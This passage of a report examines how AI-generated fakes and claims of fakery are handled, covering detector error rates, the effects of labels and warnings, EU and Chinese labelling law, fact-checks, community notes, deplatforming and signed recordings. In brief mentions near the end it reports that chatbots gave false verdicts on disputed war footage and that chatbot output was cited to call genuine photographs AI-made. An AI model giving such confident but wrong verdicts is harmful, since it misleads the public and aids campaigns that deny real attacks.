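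Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) help explain this collapse in *Reality Perception Gap*. They built a set of 10,000 videos, including war and crime scenes, and compressed each one as platforms do when people repost it. One of the best detectors, WaveRep, relies on faint traces that compression erases, and it was close to guessing after five reposts. Another, D3, still worked after reposting but labelled 44 per cent of the genuine videos fake. It made this mistake far more often on footage with grain, colour fringes or unsteady focus, which are all normal in phone video shot under fire. Detectors that judge whether a scene is plausible missed more fakes of wars, crimes and disasters than of other subjects, perhaps because real footage of such events is also chaotic and blurred.

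Liu and colleagues then set each of the 18 detectors so that it would wrongly flag only 1 per cent of genuine videos. The best, WaveRep, caught 14 per cent of the fakes.

If an investigator thinks a video is as likely to be fake as real, a flag from WaveRep at this setting raises the odds that it is fake to 14 to 1. If WaveRep does not flag the video, the probability that it is genuine rises only from 50 to 54 per cent. A detector can therefore help to expose a fake, but it can do little to confirm that a recording is real, which is what investigators need when an accused government calls the evidence synthetic.

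Flags are also less reliable when fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 videos were fake, WaveRep would flag 14 of them and 99 genuine videos, so about seven out of eight flags would be wrong.

Members of the public use simpler tools, which have the same problem. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five of them for NewsGuard on 15 genuine photographs of the Iran war. They also tested copies with lighter touch-ups and copies that AI had altered enough to change their meaning. The results for four of the tools were:

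| Tool | Genuine photos called AI | Touched-up photos called AI | Heavily altered photos called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

Neither Sightengine nor Hive, the fifth tool, flagged any genuine photograph as fake, but Sightengine missed two-thirds of the serious alterations. However, Hive rated a real video 96.9 per cent likely to be AI-generated, apparently because of a filter or light edit. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had posted the video to show that he was alive, and social media users cited Hive's result as proof that he was dead. Other pictures of the café where the video was filmed confirmed that it was real.

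### Labels

Even when a platform correctly labels a fake, the label has only a modest effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with images that AI had made or altered, and asked whether the events had happened. Labels lowered belief in the AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 1,354 Americans and Europeans judged claims in news posts. They correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it did not.

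People who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims that came with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims that came with labelled AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues similarly found that belief in unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much as belief in labelled ones fell. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* confirms both problems in two experiments with 11,044 people. This would help a denial campaign that uses old but genuine footage, since that footage would never carry an AI label.

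Labels may not make AI-written text less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies. Most participants believed the label, yet the arguments moved their views by almost 10 percentage points whether it named AI or a human expert as the writer.

A warning about a specific video does more. In the second experiment in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a fictional official apparently confess to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average rating was 2.14 among those who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those told that this video was a deepfake. It was −0.29 among those who saw a version in which noise drowned out the confession, so the warning removed about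 60 per cent of the video's effect. Some participants may have been unsure how to treat evidence about an invented person. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a deepfake of a witness accusing somebody of a crime, and found that undermining the witness's credibility did not make a warning work better.

The bribery experiment also included a genuine recording of the confession. Without a warning, viewers rated the official's guilt at 2.18. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered this to 1.49, and a false statement that the video was a deepfake lowered it to 1.29. The groups had only about 40 people each, but the result suggests that a wrongdoer can benefit from a mistaken label or even a general warning about fakes.

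Many people already doubt genuine pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and those who did rated the outlet about 10 percentage points lower. Labels did little to correct this mistake.

### The legal duty to label

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to add machine-readable marks to what the systems generate, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). A voluntary code for companies combines signed data with invisible watermarks,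 so that one may survive if the other is lost (Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026)).

A company that does not mark its content can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the common technical standards are still unfinished. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Poland opened the first national enforcement office only on 28 October. The rules on making different companies' watermark detectors work together do not apply until 2 February 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. It is too early to tell whether the law has changed what people see online.

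China's rules, which date from September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden data, and they penalise people who remove labels or mislabel human-made content as AI-generated, as Pawelczyk and colleagues explain. The penalty for mislabelling addresses a real harm, but it also lets a government that censors the news decide which pictures count as genuine. California, India, South Korea and Vietnam have also passed or prepared labelling rules, while in 2025 the United States dropped a federal effort to promote watermarks.

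Labelling laws mostly bind companies that want to sell their products legally. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes, and a foreign propaganda office can run an open model on its own computers. These laws will therefore catch advertisers and careless users more often than governments hiding an attack.

### Corrections

Fact-checks work better than labels, at least on people who read them. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). Fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The researchers showed participants the corrections, but outside an experiment, many people who see a fake never see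 the correction.

Users of X, formerly Twitter, can propose notes correcting a post, but X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes. Once a note appeared, users reposted the post 46 per cent less than they otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only 12 per cent, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Opposing sides may also never agree on a note about a disputed atrocity. Even when a correction appears, the fake may stay online. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, describes a false video of a ruined Tel Aviv that remained online after fact-checkers had debunked it and users had added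 a note.

AI can also weaken false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the change lasted at least two months. A chatbot could answer a denial campaign's many small technical claims in the same way, but not in the first days after an attack, when it has few reliable sources. anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, report that chatbots gave false verdicts on disputed footage during the June 2025 war.

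None of these three studies focused on a government's denial of an attack, so the size of the effect in such cases is unknown. People who distrust inspectors may also distrust fact-checkers.

### Removal

In March 2022 the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Marcel Caesmann and colleagues (2024), in *Censorship in Democracy*, compared tweets from before and after the ban. The tweets of users who had interacted with the two outlets became less pro-Russian, but the effect disappeared within about two weeks. Other pro-Russian accounts had become more active, which may have filled the gap. The study measured what people tweeted, so it doesn't show how many still read or watched the banned outlets.

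Removing accounts can have a larger effect. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts. Stefan McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, found that less misinformation circulated afterwards, including among people who had followed the suspended accounts. The suspensions may not explain all of the drop, because the riot itself may have changed what people shared. The suspended accounts also belonged mostly to real Americans with established followers. A state can replace fake accounts more easily, and removing a network that few people follow has little effect.

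Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) warn in *Beyond Spam Bots* that aggressive removal may strengthen conspiracy theories, but they do not measure the effect. Removal can also destroy evidence, as it did when YouTube's automated filter deleted videos of attacks on Syrian civilians.

### Recordings without a signature

These tools are most useful to investigators, who can ask for the original file, check its signature and compare several detectors without treating any of them as decisive. They also suit institutions that can safely identify themselves. Inspectors could sign footage as they record it, and satellite companies could sign images before selling them. A forger could still publish a false picture of a data centre, but the company could immediately show that it was not one of its images.

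The public usually sees only a compressed copy of a file and someone else's account of the analysis, so false analysis can easily mislead people. On 1 March 2026 Erfan Kouchari, who worked for a state-affiliated Iranian agency, photographed the aftermath of a strike in Tehran. An X user posted coloured "heatmaps" of his pictures, along with output from two chatbots, and said the photographs were very probably AI-made. Experts who looked at the heatmaps for anlen and Alimardani doubted that they came from any real forensic method, and one thought the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated. A week later another account attacked a *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran. It had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, which made the results meaningless, but the thread drew over 600,000 views.

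Kouchari posted his originals beside the edited versions. He later deleted the post after writing that even the raw photographs would not convince his accusers. The strongest evidence for him came from a second photographer, who had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. Investigators can look for such confirmation even when a picture has no provenance data.

Witnesses who are in danger may have to leave out the data attached to their recordings, because it could help the police find them. If viewers learn to expect a signature, they may distrust recordings without one, and a government could treat the missing data as proof of fraud. Alimardani and Rigot want witnesses to control this data and platforms to keep it when people upload files.

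An archive or inspectorate could also digitally sign a recording with its own key when it receives it. The signature would show that nobody had altered the recording since then, without identifying the witness. Investigators would still have to check the recording's earlier history in other ways.
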